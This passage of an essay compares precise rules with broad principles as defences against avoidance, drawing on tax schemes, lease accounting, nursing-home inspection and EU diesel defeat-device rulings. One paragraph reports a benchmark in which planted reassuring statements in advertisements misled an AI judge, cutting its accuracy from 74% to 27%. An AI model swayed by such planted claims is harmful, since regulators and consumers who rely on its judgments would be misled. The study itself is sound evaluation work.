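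Precise procedures were also easier for the homes to get around. If inspectors counted how many residents attended activities, managers could wheel in sleeping residents. "Give us the rules and we'll play the game," one administrator said. Australian managers did not know what evidence inspectors would look for, so they had more reason to attend to the residents' care.

Braithwaite and Braithwaite acknowledge that their samples were small and that they did not test whether inspectors in different Australian states agreed. They also acknowledge that inspectors who look only briefly can agree with each other and miss the same things. American inspectors watched nurses hand out medicines and often found errors in 10% or more of cases, a problem that inspectors did not uncover on the usual Australian visit.

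The standards also did not protect Australian residents permanently. Australia replaced the system with a form of accreditation in the late 1990s, and Sheehy (2019), in *Bupa's nursing home scandal is more evidence of a deep crisis*, reports that 45 of the 72 homes run by the company Bupa had failed health and safety standards. Those failures are weak evidence about the earlier standards, but they are a reason to think the earlier success depended on the period and on the people who ran the system.

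### The lease threshold

Inspectors' consistency is only indirect evidence about avoidance. Accounting researchers have looked at avoidance itself, often using the rules on leases.

A company that borrows to buy an aircraft shows the aircraft and the debt on its balance sheet, while a company that rents one for a week shows neither. A long lease can resemble either a purchase or a short rental, so accountants needed a test. From the 1970s, the American standard treated a lease as a purchase if it met any of four conditions. Two were numerical: the lease lasted at least 75% of the asset's useful life, or the present value of the payments was at least 90% of the asset's value.

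Suppose an aircraft is worth $100 million and will fly for 20 years. A 14-year lease with payments worth $89 million is under both limits, and if it also avoids the other two conditions, the airline reports no debt for the aircraft. If the payments are worth $90 million, the airline has to report the whole amount. Under the international standard, the test was instead whether the lease transferred substantially all the risks and rewards of ownership, with no percentages given.

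For *Evidence from Auditors about Managers' and Auditors' Earnings Management Decisions* (2002), Mark Nelson, John Elliott and Robin Tarpley surveyed 253 auditors from one large firm, who described 515 occasions on which they believed a client was trying to manipulate its reported earnings. Managers tended to design transactions to fit the standard when it was precise, as with the 14-year lease, and to rely on convenient judgments when it was imprecise, for example about how many customers would fail to pay. Auditors were less likely to insist on a correction in these cases than when managers used either technique with the other kind of standard.

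So vague wording changed the method of manipulation without ending it, and managers who chose the right method were more likely to get their way. But the survey covers only attempts that auditors noticed and remembered, so it cannot show which kind of standard produces more manipulation overall.

*Principles-Based versus Rules-Based Accounting Standards* (Christopher Agoglia, Timothy Doupnik and George Tsakumis, 2011) reports an experiment in which finance chiefs classified a lease under either a precise standard or a less precise one. Those with the less precise standard were less likely to choose the aggressive treatment, which kept the lease off the balance sheet. The researchers also varied the strength of the company's audit committee, the group of directors who oversee its accounts. A strong committee restrained finance chiefs who had the precise standard but made little difference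 to those who had the less precise one.

This is the most direct evidence that principles restrain firms, though the finance chiefs were deciding a hypothetical case with no bonus at stake. They also knew that in practice an auditor, and perhaps a regulator or a court, would review a decision like theirs. An earlier experiment by Karim Jamal and Hun-Tong Tan (2010) suggests that the type of reviewer matters. Financial managers were told to expect an auditor who focused on principles, one who focused on rules, or one inclined to side with the client. Replacing the rule with a principle reduced aggressive reporting of leases only when managers expected the auditor who focused on principles.

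Since 2019, both American and international accounting standards have required companies to put nearly all leases longer than a year on the balance sheet. A company can still avoid this by leasing an aircraft for 12 months at a time, but it then gives up its long-term right to the aircraft. The change largely removed the benefit of being on one side of the old line, which making the line sharper or vaguer would not have done.

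### What principles depend on

Regulators like principles because they can cover conduct that nobody foresaw. In 2004 five traders at Citigroup in London used a program to sell €12.9 billion of European government bonds within seconds, then bought back €3.8 billion at lower prices. The trades disrupted several markets for days. They broke no specific rule, so the Financial Services Authority (FSA), then Britain's financial regulator, relied on two general principles, which required firms to act with due care and to manage their risks. It fined Citigroup £4 million and took back its profit of £9.96 million.

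Black warns against attributing this to the wording alone. American and British accounting provisions on the kind of entities Enron used were almost identical, and the two systems differed more in how people applied the provisions than in their wording. Yet British regulators presented theirs as "principles-based" and escaped much of the criticism after Enron collapsed.

According to Black, a rule or principle is certain when the regulator, the firm and whoever settles disputes all understand it the same way. Precise wording can help create that shared understanding, but it stops helping when there is so much of it that readers get lost. The Australian nursing homes had worked hard to build a shared understanding of their standards. 93% of their directors of nursing had attended a course on them, and when 410 directors rated their own homes, they agreed with the inspectors 92% of the time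 on average.

Without a shared understanding, principles can have the opposite of their intended effects. Black describes seven such paradoxes, three of which concern what firms think a principle requires. First, a regulator may give a principle a precise meaning that outsiders do not know. The London Stock Exchange's junior market had no written minimum for the proportion of shares a company had to offer the public, but in practice the Exchange expected at least 10%. Second, a regulator can make matters worse by trying to explain itself. The FSA produced so many speeches and papers that compliance staff searched each one for hints of a new requirement. Third, firms afraid of guessing wrong may behave cautiously or buy similar systems from the same consultants, leaving the promised flexibility unused.

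Enforcement creates a fourth difficulty. If the regulator never punishes a breach of principle, firms stop taking the principle seriously, but if it punishes every wrong guess, they demand detailed rules to protect themselves. Inside the firm, principles give compliance staff more responsibility, which helps a strong department but overwhelms a weak one. Principles are also supposed to make firms think about what is right, but a firm that cannot predict the regulator's view may instead estimate the likelihood and severity of a penalty and treat breaking the principle as an option.

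The last paradox, which Black considers the most important, is about trust. A firm has to trust the regulator to apply a principle predictably, and the regulator has to trust the firm to try to achieve the principle's purpose. Working under principles can strengthen that trust, but principles work badly unless some of it already exists.

The financial crisis destroyed much of the support for principles-based regulation. After the bank Northern Rock failed, a parliamentary committee found that the FSA had "systematically failed in its duty" to prevent the bank from endangering the financial system. The committee criticized how the FSA decided which risks to supervise, not the breadth of its principles, but risk-based supervision and principles-based regulation lost favor together. In 2009 Hector Sants, the FSA's chief executive, said that principles do not work with people who have none.

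In *Principles-Based Securities Regulation in the Wake of the Global Financial Crisis*, Ford draws the narrower lesson that principles are risky without an effective regulator behind them, and that a rush back to detailed rules would be a mistake. British regulators seem to have eventually agreed. The FSA's successor, the Financial Conduct Authority, now has a very broad principle, the Consumer Duty, which requires firms to deliver good outcomes for retail customers.

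### Who decides what the words mean

Schauer's *Rules and the Rule of Law* (1991) treats rules mainly as ways to allocate power. A speed limit takes a decision away from the driver and the police officer, whereas an instruction to drive safely lets the driver decide first what is safe and the officer and the court decide later. On this view, broad wording gives power to whoever interprets it, and how strict it is depends on them. The evidence on avoidance is therefore easier to understand when we ask who interpreted the rule.

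In the Australian nursing homes, the principle was interpreted partly by the residents. Managers complained that two homes had served identical food and received different ratings. The inspectors saw no inconsistency, because they were asking whether the residents liked the food, and the residents of one home did not. A manager could not answer that question with a record of food temperatures. For Citigroup, the interpreter was a regulator that could fine it. In Jamal and Tan's experiment, the interpreter was the auditor, and the principle had little effect when the auditor was inclined to agree with the client.

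A broad definition in British company law still left firms room to interpret it in their own favor. To stop orphan subsidiaries, Parliament in 1989 replaced the narrow test of control over the board's composition with a wider test of whether the parent "actually exercised" control. McBarnet reports that the drafters deliberately refused to define the phrase. Companies responded with the "deadlocked joint venture", in which two companies each owned half of a business. Each claimed that it did not actually exercise control, so the business stayed out of both sets of accounts. The claim may even have been true, but the law's purpose was to show investors the debts behind a group, and a test of control, however broad, did not ensure that.

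An independent interpreter also has to look beyond the documents. Sarkar (2026), in *A Four-Axis Trustworthiness Benchmark for LLM-as-Judge in Principle-Based Regulation*, tested whether an AI model could judge if invented cryptoasset advertisements met British regulatory principles. Under one principle, the Consumer Duty, the model judged 74% of ordinary examples correctly. Sarkar then added reassuring statements, such as a claim that the client could absorb a total loss, to advertisements that broke the principle. Accuracy fell to 27% because the model accepted the statements as evidence. Under a second principle, which requires advertisements to be fair, clear and not misleading, accuracy stayed at 92%. The test used only 28 altered advertisements across the two principles, Sarkar alone set the correct answers, and newer models may do better. But an American nursing-home inspector could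 make the same mistake by checking the paperwork and not the patient.

A broad principle restrains a firm when an outsider can decide what the principle means, find out what the firm did, and penalize violations. The outsider and the firms must also agree enough about the principle's purpose that honest firms can predict the outsider's decisions. Without these conditions, a firm can do what it wanted to do anyway and describe it as compliance.

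Precise rules hold up better in that situation because they leave the person enforcing them less to argue about. Black points out that an official facing a reluctant firm can argue for hours about what a "safe system of work" requires, but can just measure the fire doors. Precise rules help compliance officers in the same way when they need to refuse a request from management. Anthropic's policy makes a member of its own staff responsible for interpreting it. That person could stretch a promise to apply "adequate" safeguards more easily than a promise to stop at a particular test score, even though the company can also tailor its conduct to the score.

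## Have general anti-avoidance rules and purpose clauses worked?

Legislators can combine precise rules with broad principles by keeping the rules and adding a power to override them. A *general anti-avoidance rule* lets an authority disregard an arrangement that fits the specific rules but defeats their purpose. A *purpose clause* is a milder device that states what a rule is for and so guides how courts read the rest of its text. Without either device, judges have sometimes reached a similar result by looking past an arrangement's legal form to its substance.

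### Reading a scheme as a whole

In 1973 a British company, W. T. Ramsay Ltd, sold a farm at a taxable gain of about £188,000. It then bought a ready-made scheme to produce a loss of similar size:

1. Ramsay paid about £185,000 for shares in a newly formed company and lent that company two sums of £218,750, each at 11% interest.
2. The loan agreement let Ramsay lower the interest on one loan to zero and raise the interest on the other to 22%. The second loan was now worth much more, and Ramsay sold it for £393,750, a profit of £175,000.
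3. The new company had to repay the second loan at its higher value, although it had received only £218,750. This used up most of its money, so Ramsay's shares lost most of their value.

Ramsay had gained £175,000 on the loan and lost about as much on the shares. It argued that the gain was exempt because the law did not tax an original lender's profit on an ordinary debt, and it set the loss against its profit on the farm.

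British courts had usually examined such schemes one step at a time, and each step was genuine. In 1981 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that judges could consider the scheme as a whole. As a whole, the scheme had given Ramsay neither a gain nor a loss.

Under the test that developed from the case, a court works out what kind of transaction the tax provision is meant to cover, then decides whether the facts, viewed realistically, amount to one. In *UBS AG and Another v Revenue and Customs* (2016), the Supreme Court applied this test to two banks that had paid bonuses in shares and claimed an exemption for shares that an employee might have to give up. According to UKSC Blog's *New Judgment* (2016), UBS employees would have to give up their shares if the London stock market rose by a specified amount within three weeks, and Deutsche Bank employees would if they resigned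 or were dismissed for misconduct within six weeks. Neither condition was likely to be met, and employees could later exchange the shares for cash. The Court held unanimously that the exemption covered only conditions with a business purpose, and the banks had added theirs to get the exemption.

The test does not catch every circular scheme, because some provisions do not depend on commercial reality. In *MacNiven (Inspector of Taxes) v Westmoreland Investments Ltd* (2001), a company borrowed money from its lender to pay the interest it owed that lender, then claimed a tax deduction for the payment. The House of Lords allowed the deduction. Paying a debt is a legal concept, so an act that legally discharged the debt counted as payment, whatever its commercial purpose.

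Taxpayers can use the test too. RPC's *Tribunal accepts taxpayers' Ramsay argument and allows their appeals* (2025) describes a partnership that had used circular financing to create tax losses. The tax authority wanted to tax the licence fees the partnership had received, but the taxpayers successfully argued that, viewed realistically, the fees were not income.

### Writing the power into a statute

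After Ramsay, it seemed that British courts might tax the real-world results of almost any scheme. *The United Kingdom's general anti-abuse rule in tax* recounts how they instead reduced the doctrine to an ordinary method of interpreting statutes, while tax law filled up with narrow anti-avoidance provisions. In 2013 Parliament added a general anti-abuse rule, known as the GAAR. His Majesty's Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the successor to the Inland Revenue, applies it in four steps:

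1. HMRC decides whether a tax advantage was the main purpose of an arrangement, or one of its main purposes.
2. It decides whether the arrangement is abusive, meaning that entering into it or carrying it out "cannot reasonably be regarded as a reasonable course of action".
3. It refers the case to an independent advisory panel, and three members of the panel give an opinion.
4. If HMRC still thinks that the rule applies, it makes a "just and reasonable" adjustment to the tax. The taxpayer can appeal, and the court must take the panel's opinion into account but need not follow it.

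The second step is the "double reasonableness" test. A judge who considers a scheme unreasonable must also be satisfied that nobody could reasonably take the opposite view. According to Tax Adviser's *A review of cases that have gone to the GAAR panel* (2022), the relevant evidence includes whether the result is consistent with the principles behind the legislation, whether the scheme exploits a shortcoming in it, and whether any steps are contrived or abnormal. Since September 2016, a taxpayer who loses can face a penalty of up to 60%.

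American courts developed a similar doctrine from the 1930s, and Congress put it into the tax code in 2010. Where the doctrine is relevant, a transaction has *economic substance* only if it meaningfully changes the taxpayer's economic position apart from federal income tax and the taxpayer had a substantial purpose other than saving that tax. An older transaction that would fail this test is Karl Knetsch's purchase of $4 million of annuity bonds from an insurance company in 1953, using money borrowed almost entirely from the same company. The bonds earned 2.5% and the loan cost 3.5%, so he was bound to lose money before tax. He paid $140,000 of interest in advance, borrowed $99,000 back within days, and claimed a deduction for the interest. The Supreme Court disallowed the deduction in 1960. Under the 2010 law, a taxpayer who fails the test also owes a penalty of 20% of the unpaid tax, or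 40% if they did not disclose the transaction, and good faith is no defense.

Canada has had a general rule since 1988. It applies if there is a tax benefit, a transaction carried out to obtain it, and a misuse or abuse of the tax provisions involved. Amendments that took effect in 2024 made the rule stronger:

- A transaction can now qualify if the tax benefit was just one of its main purposes. Before, a taxpayer could escape by showing that the transaction was primarily for something else.
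- A significant lack of economic substance now tends to indicate abuse.
- The taxpayer can owe a penalty of 25% of the tax benefit, and the government has three more years to reassess the tax. Disclosing the transaction avoids both.

Canada's Parliament also added a purpose clause, which describes the rule as a balance between taxpayers' need for certainty and the government's responsibility to protect the tax base and the fairness of the system. The clause gives neither side priority, so it may not help a judge much in a close case.

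In Australia, Part IVA of the Income Tax Assessment Act 1936 has applied since May 1981. The tax commissioner must identify a scheme and a tax benefit connected with it. The court then asks whether eight listed matters make it reasonable to conclude that someone took part in the scheme mainly to obtain that benefit. The matters include the scheme's form and substance, its timing and its effect on people's finances, so nobody has to prove what the taxpayer was thinking. Some taxpayers won by arguing that without the scheme they would have done nothing taxable, but Parliament largely closed off that argument in 2013.

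### The record in numbers

HMRC has won almost every case it has taken to the British panel. By August 2022 it had made nearly two dozen referrals and lost one, according to BKL's *Participator loans* (2022). Tax Adviser counted 19 published opinions by June 2022, at least 80% of them about contrived ways of paying employees or directors. Most of these schemes were mass-marketed, so HMRC could apply each opinion to many people. By 2021 it had issued more than 3,700 notices. The panel has continued to find against taxpayers, most recently in HMRC's *GAAR Advisory Panel opinion of 29 July 2026* (2026), on another pay scheme. The published record may be incomplete, because HMRC publishes an opinion only if it can anonymize it.

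The case HMRC lost shows the limits of the rule. When a company controlled by a few people lends money to one of its owners, it owes a tax charge if the loan is still outstanding nine months after the year ends. The charge is meant to stop owners from taking profits as loans they never repay. Pinsent Masons' *GAAR advisory panel backs UK taxpayer in anti-abuse dispute for first time* describes a company that had lent its majority shareholder £10.8 million. Shortly before the charge would have arisen, the shareholder repaid the company with money borrowed from one of its subsidiaries.

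The panel agreed that the arrangements "clearly set out to defeat the policy objectives" of the law. But the steps were not contrived, the subsidiary charged commercial interest, and the subsidiary's own loan could lead to a tax charge later. The panel also thought that loans within a group were such a "big and obvious" omission that the GAAR could not cover it. Defeating a law's purpose is not enough to break the British GAAR. If a gap is obvious, a taxpayer can reasonably believe that Parliament meant to leave it or would have to close it itself.

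HMRC also does well in court. Ross Martin's *HMRC v tax avoidance litigation league table* shows that it won 31 of the 37 cases decided in 2024–25 in which avoidance was the main issue. These cases cover avoidance of all kinds, and the wins it describes were decided on provisions more specific than the general rule. In two of them, a company lost its deduction for a loan because the loan had an "unallowable purpose". That provision applies a purpose test to one kind of transaction, and it may decide more ordinary cases than the general rule does. Win rates are a poor measure of either, since HMRC chooses which cases to fight. Canada's government has a more mixed record on harder cases, winning four of the six disputes over its general rule that the country's Supreme Court decided between 2005 and 2023.

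Schemes that a rule deters never reach a panel or a court, so Cowx and Kerr (2024), in *The General Anti-Avoidance Rule*, looked for deterrence in companies' taxes in countries that introduced or strengthened such a rule. They found that avoidance fell, most of all among companies that had previously avoided the most tax and in countries where the taxpayer bears the burden of proof. In a 2020 draft, they estimated that companies' tax bills rose by at least two percentage points of pre-tax profit, or at least $2 million for a company with $100 million of profit.

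The best evidence that general rules change behavior comes from comparing tax avoidance before and after a country adopts one, though governments often introduce other reforms at the same time, which makes the rule's effect hard to isolate. *The effect of the general anti-avoidance rule on corporate tax avoidance in China* (Leung, Richardson and Taylor, 2019) studied 517 companies and found less avoidance after China adopted a general rule in January 2008. But China replaced its whole corporate tax law on the same day and cut the main rate from 33% to 25%, which also made avoidance less valuable.

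### The true and fair override

British accounting regulators had powers at least as broad as these. Company law required accounts to give "a true and fair view", and directors had to depart from any specific rule that would prevent this. In 1994, a standard called FRS 5 also required companies to report the substance of their transactions, not just the legal form. It had taken nine years and four drafts because critics attacked it as vague, uncertain and impractical. A Financial Reporting Review Panel, created in 1991, could ask a court to order new accounts and make the directors pay for them personally.

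The panel announced that it would not let technical compliance with a standard protect misleading accounts. McBarnet reports that by 2001 the panel had never used the true and fair requirement for this purpose. It had used FRS 5 once, against a small company, and had taken nobody to court. It mainly used the true and fair requirement against companies that had cited it to depart from a rule, and it tended to make them follow the rule. McBarnet doubts that the new powers frightened companies into behaving, because practices that others in the field considered aggressive were still common.

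Since then, accounting standards have moved toward substance, but mostly by defining it in more detail. British listed groups have used international standards since 2005, and a new British standard replaced FRS 5 for most other companies in 2015. Under the international definition, an investor controls a business if it has power over the business's main activities, has a stake in the results, and can use that power to affect those results. That definition would cover an orphan subsidiary, because the parent's extra votes gave it the power.

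The override still exists, but the international standards reserve it for "extremely rare" circumstances. Its best-known use was by the French bank Société Générale, which included in its 2007 accounts the losses from closing a rogue trader's positions in January 2008. The ordinary rules would have put the losses in 2008, but the bank said that following those rules would not give a fair view.

### Two owners and no controller

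The "deadlocked joint venture", which British companies used to get around the broad definition of a subsidiary that Parliament adopted in 1989, shows how a catch-all can fail. Suppose that two property companies want to build a £300 million shopping center with £240 million of bank debt. If one of them owned the center, all the debt would appear in its group accounts. They therefore set up a company together:

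1. Each partner takes half of the shares. Each has a "participating interest", so the first part of the definition is met.
2. Each appoints half of the directors, every director has one vote, and nobody has a casting vote.
3. Neither partner can carry a decision alone, so each claims that it has not "actually exercised" control. The second part of the definition is not met.
4. Neither partner treats the company as a subsidiary, and the £240 million stays out of both sets of group debts.

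The drafters had broadened the test of control but still assumed that a business has one controller. International standards now openly permit a similar result. Each partner in a true joint venture reports its share as a single net figure, here £30 million, and gives information about the debt in the notes. Companies had once similarly argued that they could satisfy the true and fair requirement in the notes and leave the misleading numbers in the main accounts. McBarnet objects that banks and analysts calculate a company's borrowing ratios from the main numbers. But a partner that cannot sell the shopping center without the other's consent does not control it, so reporting the whole center and all its debt as that partner's own would also be misleading.

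### How broad powers shrink

A broad power can weaken without any change to its wording. This often begins when taxpayers reasonably ask how a principle applies to them, because every clear answer works like a new rule. FRS 5 eventually included detailed examples, which some companies used as material for new schemes. Under Canada's 2024 amendments, a taxpayer is excused from the penalty if it reasonably relied on its transaction being almost identical to one in official guidance or a court decision. This is fair to the taxpayer, but it also gives advisers a reason to search those documents for transactions to copy. An Australian review of business tax sought clarity about the country's general rule "without mapping the minefield", but McBarnet replies that this restates the problem.

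Lobbying can narrow an anti-avoidance power before anyone uses it. After the Ramsay decision, the Inland Revenue negotiated limits on its use of the new approach with lawyers' and accountants' professional bodies. In Canada, a 2022 government paper proposed making taxpayers prove that their transactions were not abusive. The tax lawyer Vern Krishna protested in *He Who Writes the Rules Will Win* that the government was rewriting the law to improve its results in court. The amendments left the burden of proving abuse with the government, but other people had objected too, so Krishna's protest may not have been decisive.

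Advisers also use court judgments to design new schemes, even when the tax authority wins. The judges in Ramsay had remarked that the transactions were completed quickly and had no business purpose. Advisers responded by spreading later schemes over a longer period, building in gaps and uncertainties, and adding a business purpose, which they carefully recorded in the minutes.

The damage can be greater when the tax authority loses. In the 1970s about 5,000 Australian university students became farmers for tax purposes, which let them average their income over several years and pay less tax. Australia's general anti-avoidance rule at the time, read literally, applied to almost any arrangement that reduced tax. But in 1977 the High Court ruled unanimously for one of the students, Brian Cridland, holding that taxpayers could deliberately put themselves in circumstances that qualified for a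 benefit under the statute. Parliament replaced the rule with Part IVA in 1981.

Enforcers hesitate to use their powers because a bad judgment could weaken them. "A daft judge can kill a standard," one British accounting regulator told McBarnet and Whelan. The Inland Revenue required its inspectors to get central permission before relying on Ramsay, so that a weak case would not lead to a damaging judgment. Accounting regulators also worried that a company might demand compensation if they accused it wrongly and its share price fell.

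An unused power can still deter for a while. David Tweedie, who chaired the British accounting standards body, compared it to a "cross-eyed javelin thrower" whose audience stays alert because nobody knows where the javelin will land. The audience will eventually relax if he never throws it. HMRC took the opposite risk by using the GAAR against the shareholder loans, and every adviser learned from the result one situation that the rule does not cover.

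### Diesel engines in cold weather

A purpose-based ban on *defeat devices* has held up much better in the EU Court of Justice. A 2007 regulation defines a defeat device as any element of a car's design that senses temperature, speed or some other condition and makes the emission controls less effective in circumstances that drivers can reasonably expect to meet in normal use. The regulation allows such a device if it is needed both to protect the engine from damage or accident and to operate the car safely.

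The first important case, decided in December 2020, concerned software that detected the official emissions test and turned up the controls to pass it. The manufacturer argued that weaker controls on the road protected the engine from dirt and aging. The Court ruled that engines get dirty and age in normal use, and that the exception covered only sudden damage that put the driver in danger.

In July 2022 the Court ruled on a subtler design, the "thermal window". Many diesel cars reduce nitrogen oxides, a group of harmful pollutants, by sending some exhaust gas back through the engine. In the Volkswagen cars at issue, this system worked fully only between 15 and 33 °C and below an altitude of 1,000 meters. The official test took place at 20 to 30 °C, so the cars could pass without software that recognized the test. Volkswagen had introduced the window in an update meant to remove its earlier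 test-recognizing software, and the German approval authority had accepted the update.

The Court reasoned from the regulation's aim of reducing nitrogen oxides and its requirement that cars meet the limits in normal use:

1. Temperatures below 15 °C are normal in much of Europe, so a system that weakens below 15 °C is a defeat device.
2. The exception applies only if the device is strictly necessary to avoid an immediate risk of damage or accident that would endanger people in the car as it is driven, and if no other technical solution was available when the car was approved.
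3. Even then, a device that would operate for most of the year cannot qualify, because the exception would apply more often than the ban.

The deadlocked joint venture escaped the third step. The Court refused to let an exception defeat its rule, even if a manufacturer could fit its engine within the exception's wording.

The Court also allowed more people and groups to enforce the ban. In November 2022 it held that environmental groups must be able to challenge approvals in national courts. In March 2023 it held that buyers must have a right to compensation from the manufacturer if an illegal device has caused them damage. Germany's highest civil court then set the usual compensation at 5% to 15% of the purchase price, and ruled that carelessness by the manufacturer was enough to make it liable.

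These rulings defeated the manufacturers' arguments, but the ban had done much less to restrain their conduct. Manufacturers had sold millions of diesel cars, with European regulators' approval, before the Court explained what the 2007 ban meant. Researchers and regulators in the United States exposed Volkswagen's original software in 2015.

### Do these powers make officials arbitrary?

Lawyers argue that citizens should be able to tell from the law what is forbidden. A general anti-avoidance rule (GAAR) lets an official tax someone who followed every specific provision, and that person may not learn about the tax until years later. Taxation's *Rule of tax law "at risk"* (2015) reports that the Law Society, which represents solicitors in England and Wales, criticized the British GAAR for deliberately creating uncertainty. Courts have occasionally agreed with this kind of objection. In May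 2004, Poland's Constitutional Tribunal struck down a general rule introduced the year before.

John Prebble and Rebecca Prebble accept in *Does the Use of General Anti-Avoidance Rules to Combat Tax Avoidance Breach…* (2010) that such rules are uncertain. In a later chapter, they argue that the nature of avoidance justifies this departure from certainty. With a precise ban, advisers would know exactly what to design around. This is a good reply to someone who has bought an artificial loss, but a weaker one to an ordinary business that cannot tell whether officials will consider its reorganization artificial.

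British safeguards are meant to protect the second group. HMRC must prove that an arrangement is abusive, and the double reasonableness test favours the taxpayer where people could reasonably disagree. Under HMRC (2020) guidance, one central directorate considers every possible case, so that a local inspector cannot use the rule as a threat. The advisory panel gives its opinion before HMRC can act. Under HMRC's *GAAR Advisory Panel Terms of Reference* (2018), the panel also reviews the guidance and decides whether to approve it.

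Other critics thought these safeguards would make the rule useless. Tax Research UK's *The new General Anti-Abuse Rule panel is all from the tax profession* (2013) warned that the panel shared the outlook of the people who sold the schemes, and that one dissenting member could in effect veto a case. By 2022, however, every published case had produced a single agreed opinion, almost always for HMRC. But HMRC may have referred only blatant schemes, in which case the panel could be discouraging it from pursuing less obvious ones without having to disagree with it.

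Cowx and Kerr found the largest reductions in avoidance where the taxpayer had to prove its case, but *The burden of proof in taxation disputes* argues that Australia's use of this arrangement in Part IVA offends the rule of law. Placing the burden on the tax authority would make a rule fairer, but it would probably reduce avoidance less.

### When a broad power works

When a broad power succeeded, a court could state the rule's purpose and check the facts against it. A tax on gains is meant to tax what someone actually gained, and Ramsay's accounts showed that the scheme as a whole had produced almost nothing. Emissions rules are meant to keep cars clean in normal use, and anyone with the right equipment can measure a car's exhaust at 10 °C. It was much harder to say whether half of a shopping center was under someone's control.

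Someone also had to be willing to bring the case. The accounting panel was the main enforcer of the true and fair requirement, so its caution largely determined how much effect the requirement had. The diesel ban depended less on a national regulator, because car owners and environmental groups could go to court when the regulator had approved the car. HMRC can use a single panel opinion against thousands of people who bought the same scheme, which makes one referral worth the risk.

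A failed scheme must also leave the firm worse off than if it had paid what it owed in the first place. Suppose a scheme would save £1 million and has a one in four chance of surviving a challenge. If the authority is certain to challenge it and failure means only paying the £1 million, the firm gains £250,000 on average, before interest and advisers' fees. With a 60% penalty for failure, the firm loses £200,000 on average. But if the authority challenges only half of such schemes, the firm gains £400,000 on average despite the penalty, so even a heavy penalty deters firms only if the authority is prepared to enforce it.

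## How can avoidance be told from an honest reading?

Many lawyers would reject the question. They would say that anyone may do what the words of a rule allow, and that critics who appeal to the rule's "spirit" are trying to enforce a rule nobody passed.

### The case for the letter

The classic British statement of this view is the House of Lords' *Inland Revenue Comrs v Duke of Westminster* (1935). The Duke owed surtax, an extra income tax on the rich. He could not deduct his servants' wages from his taxable income, but he could deduct annual payments he had bound himself to make by deed. In 1930 he began signing deeds that promised his employees weekly sums for seven years, if he and they lived that long. His gardener, Frank Allman, would receive 38 shillings a week whether he worked or not. The Duke's solicitors wrote to Allman that he could still claim full wages on top, but that they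 expected him to take only enough to bring his total up to his old pay. Allman kept working for the same total pay, and the Duke deducted 38 shillings of it each week.

The tax authority argued that the payments were wages in substance. The Lords disagreed by four to one. Lord Tomlin wrote that people may arrange their affairs to owe less tax, even if the authority does not appreciate their ingenuity. Lord Russell added that only the plain words of a statute, not a court's view of its spirit, can make someone liable. Lord Macmillan pointed out that the deeds had real consequences, because Allman could leave, work for someone else and still collect his 38 shillings.

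The American judge Learned Hand defended tax planning just as firmly. In *Helvering v. Gregory* (1934), he wrote that "there is not even a patriotic duty to increase one's taxes". Dissenting in the Second Circuit's *Commissioner of Internal Revenue v. Newman* (1947), he called it "mere cant" to demand, in the name of morals, more than the law does.

Leo Katz, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, argues that loopholes are not defects. He disputes the usual explanation, that drafters fail to match a rule's words to its purpose. In *Why What Everybody Thinks About Loopholes Must Be Wrong*, published on The Volokh Conspiracy, he argues that devout people look for loopholes too. Observant Jews have hired gentiles to turn on lights on the Sabbath, and they did not think that God had drafted the commandment badly.

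His own explanation, in The Volokh Conspiracy's *The Real Reason for Loopholes*, comes from the theory of voting. Suppose that a legislature has three groups of equal size:

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The bill | No change | The amended bill |
| B | No change | The amended bill | The bill |
| C | The amended bill | The bill | No change |

Groups A and C prefer the bill to no change, so it would pass. An opponent proposes the amendment, and B and C vote for it. In the final vote, A and B reject the amended bill. The opponent has defeated a bill that had majority support, although everyone voted for what they preferred. Katz thinks the opponent did nothing wrong, because each of the three options loses to another and none can be singled out as what the legislature "truly" wanted.

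A legal rule weighs several considerations, much as a vote combines the preferences of several voters, and Katz argues that this lets people manipulate rules in similar ways to votes. Katz and Sandroni (2022), in *Circumvention of Law and the Hidden Logic Behind it*, prove a version of this claim. They treat a legal system as a function that takes a person's options and returns the legal ones. A person manipulates the system by adding or removing options so that something illegal becomes legal. For example, if killing an attacker is illegal when you can escape but legal when you can't, you could make it legal by blocking your own escape.

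They prove that nobody can manipulate a legal system in this way if, and only if, a single ranking of all possible acts underlies it, with the legal acts in any situation being the highest-ranked ones available. Then they argue that no reasonable system has such a ranking. Suppose a gang wants you to help rob a bank:

- If the gang threatens you with severe pain, you may help or endure the pain, so the two rank equally.
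- If your only choice is between suffering the pain and losing a manuscript you have written, you may choose either, so these rank equally too.
- If the gang threatens only to destroy the manuscript, you must refuse to help, so losing the manuscript ranks above helping.

The first two judgments imply that helping and losing the manuscript rank equally, which contradicts the third. Lawmakers can add anti-evasion rules that depend on what options a person had earlier, but people can respond by maneuvering earlier still. A law that nobody could evade would have to make each act always legal or always illegal, so it could not allow self-defense. *A Theory of Loopholes* (2010) concludes from this that a lawyer who exploits a loophole deserves no more moral criticism than a shrewd parliamentarian.

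### The reply

The proof shows that any workable legal system will have loopholes, but this does not make every use of one innocent. Katz and Sandroni's examples of circumvention include giving shares to someone who pays a lower rate of tax and provoking an attack to injure the attacker in "self-defense". Most people would judge these very differently, and the theorem cannot explain why. A single provision can also still have a purpose even though no single ranking lies behind the whole legal system.

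Hand's remark about patriotic duty comes from a judgment against the taxpayer. Evelyn Gregory owned a company that held 1,000 shares in another business, Monitor. If her company had sold the shares and paid her the proceeds, it would have owed tax on the gain and she would have owed surtax on the dividend. Instead, on 18 September 1928 she set up a new company, Averill. Three days later her old company transferred the Monitor shares to Averill, and Averill issued all its shares to her. On 24 September she dissolved Averill, took the Monitor shares and sold them for $133,333.33. She reported a capital gain of $76,007.88, which was taxed much less than a dividend would have been.

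American law let shareholders receive shares in a corporate "reorganization" without immediate tax. It defined the term to include a transfer of assets to another company that the first company or its shareholders controlled immediately afterward. Gregory's transfer met the literal wording of this definition. The Board of Tax Appeals had ruled for her, reasoning that such a detailed statute left little room to infer further requirements.

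Hand accepted that detail narrows interpretation but wrote that a sentence can mean more than its separate words, "as a melody is more than the notes". Congress had wanted to let businesses regroup their assets without paying tax on profits that the owners had not yet taken out. It had assumed that they would do this for business reasons, but Averill did no business. Hand treated the company and the transfer as real but held that they were not what Congress meant by a reorganization. The Supreme Court agreed in 1935, a few months before the Lords decided the Duke's case.

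Courts make this kind of judgment routinely. Hand cited two earlier cases in which a company sold all its assets for cash and short-term notes and called the sale a merger. The sales fit the statutory definition, but the courts refused to treat them as mergers because the sellers had no continuing interest in the business.

### Can a court invent the purpose afterward?

Rules often serve several purposes, and legislators who disagree may pass a rule without settling which purpose matters most. A judge or critic can then choose the purpose that condemns the conduct and present it as what the legislators intended from the start.

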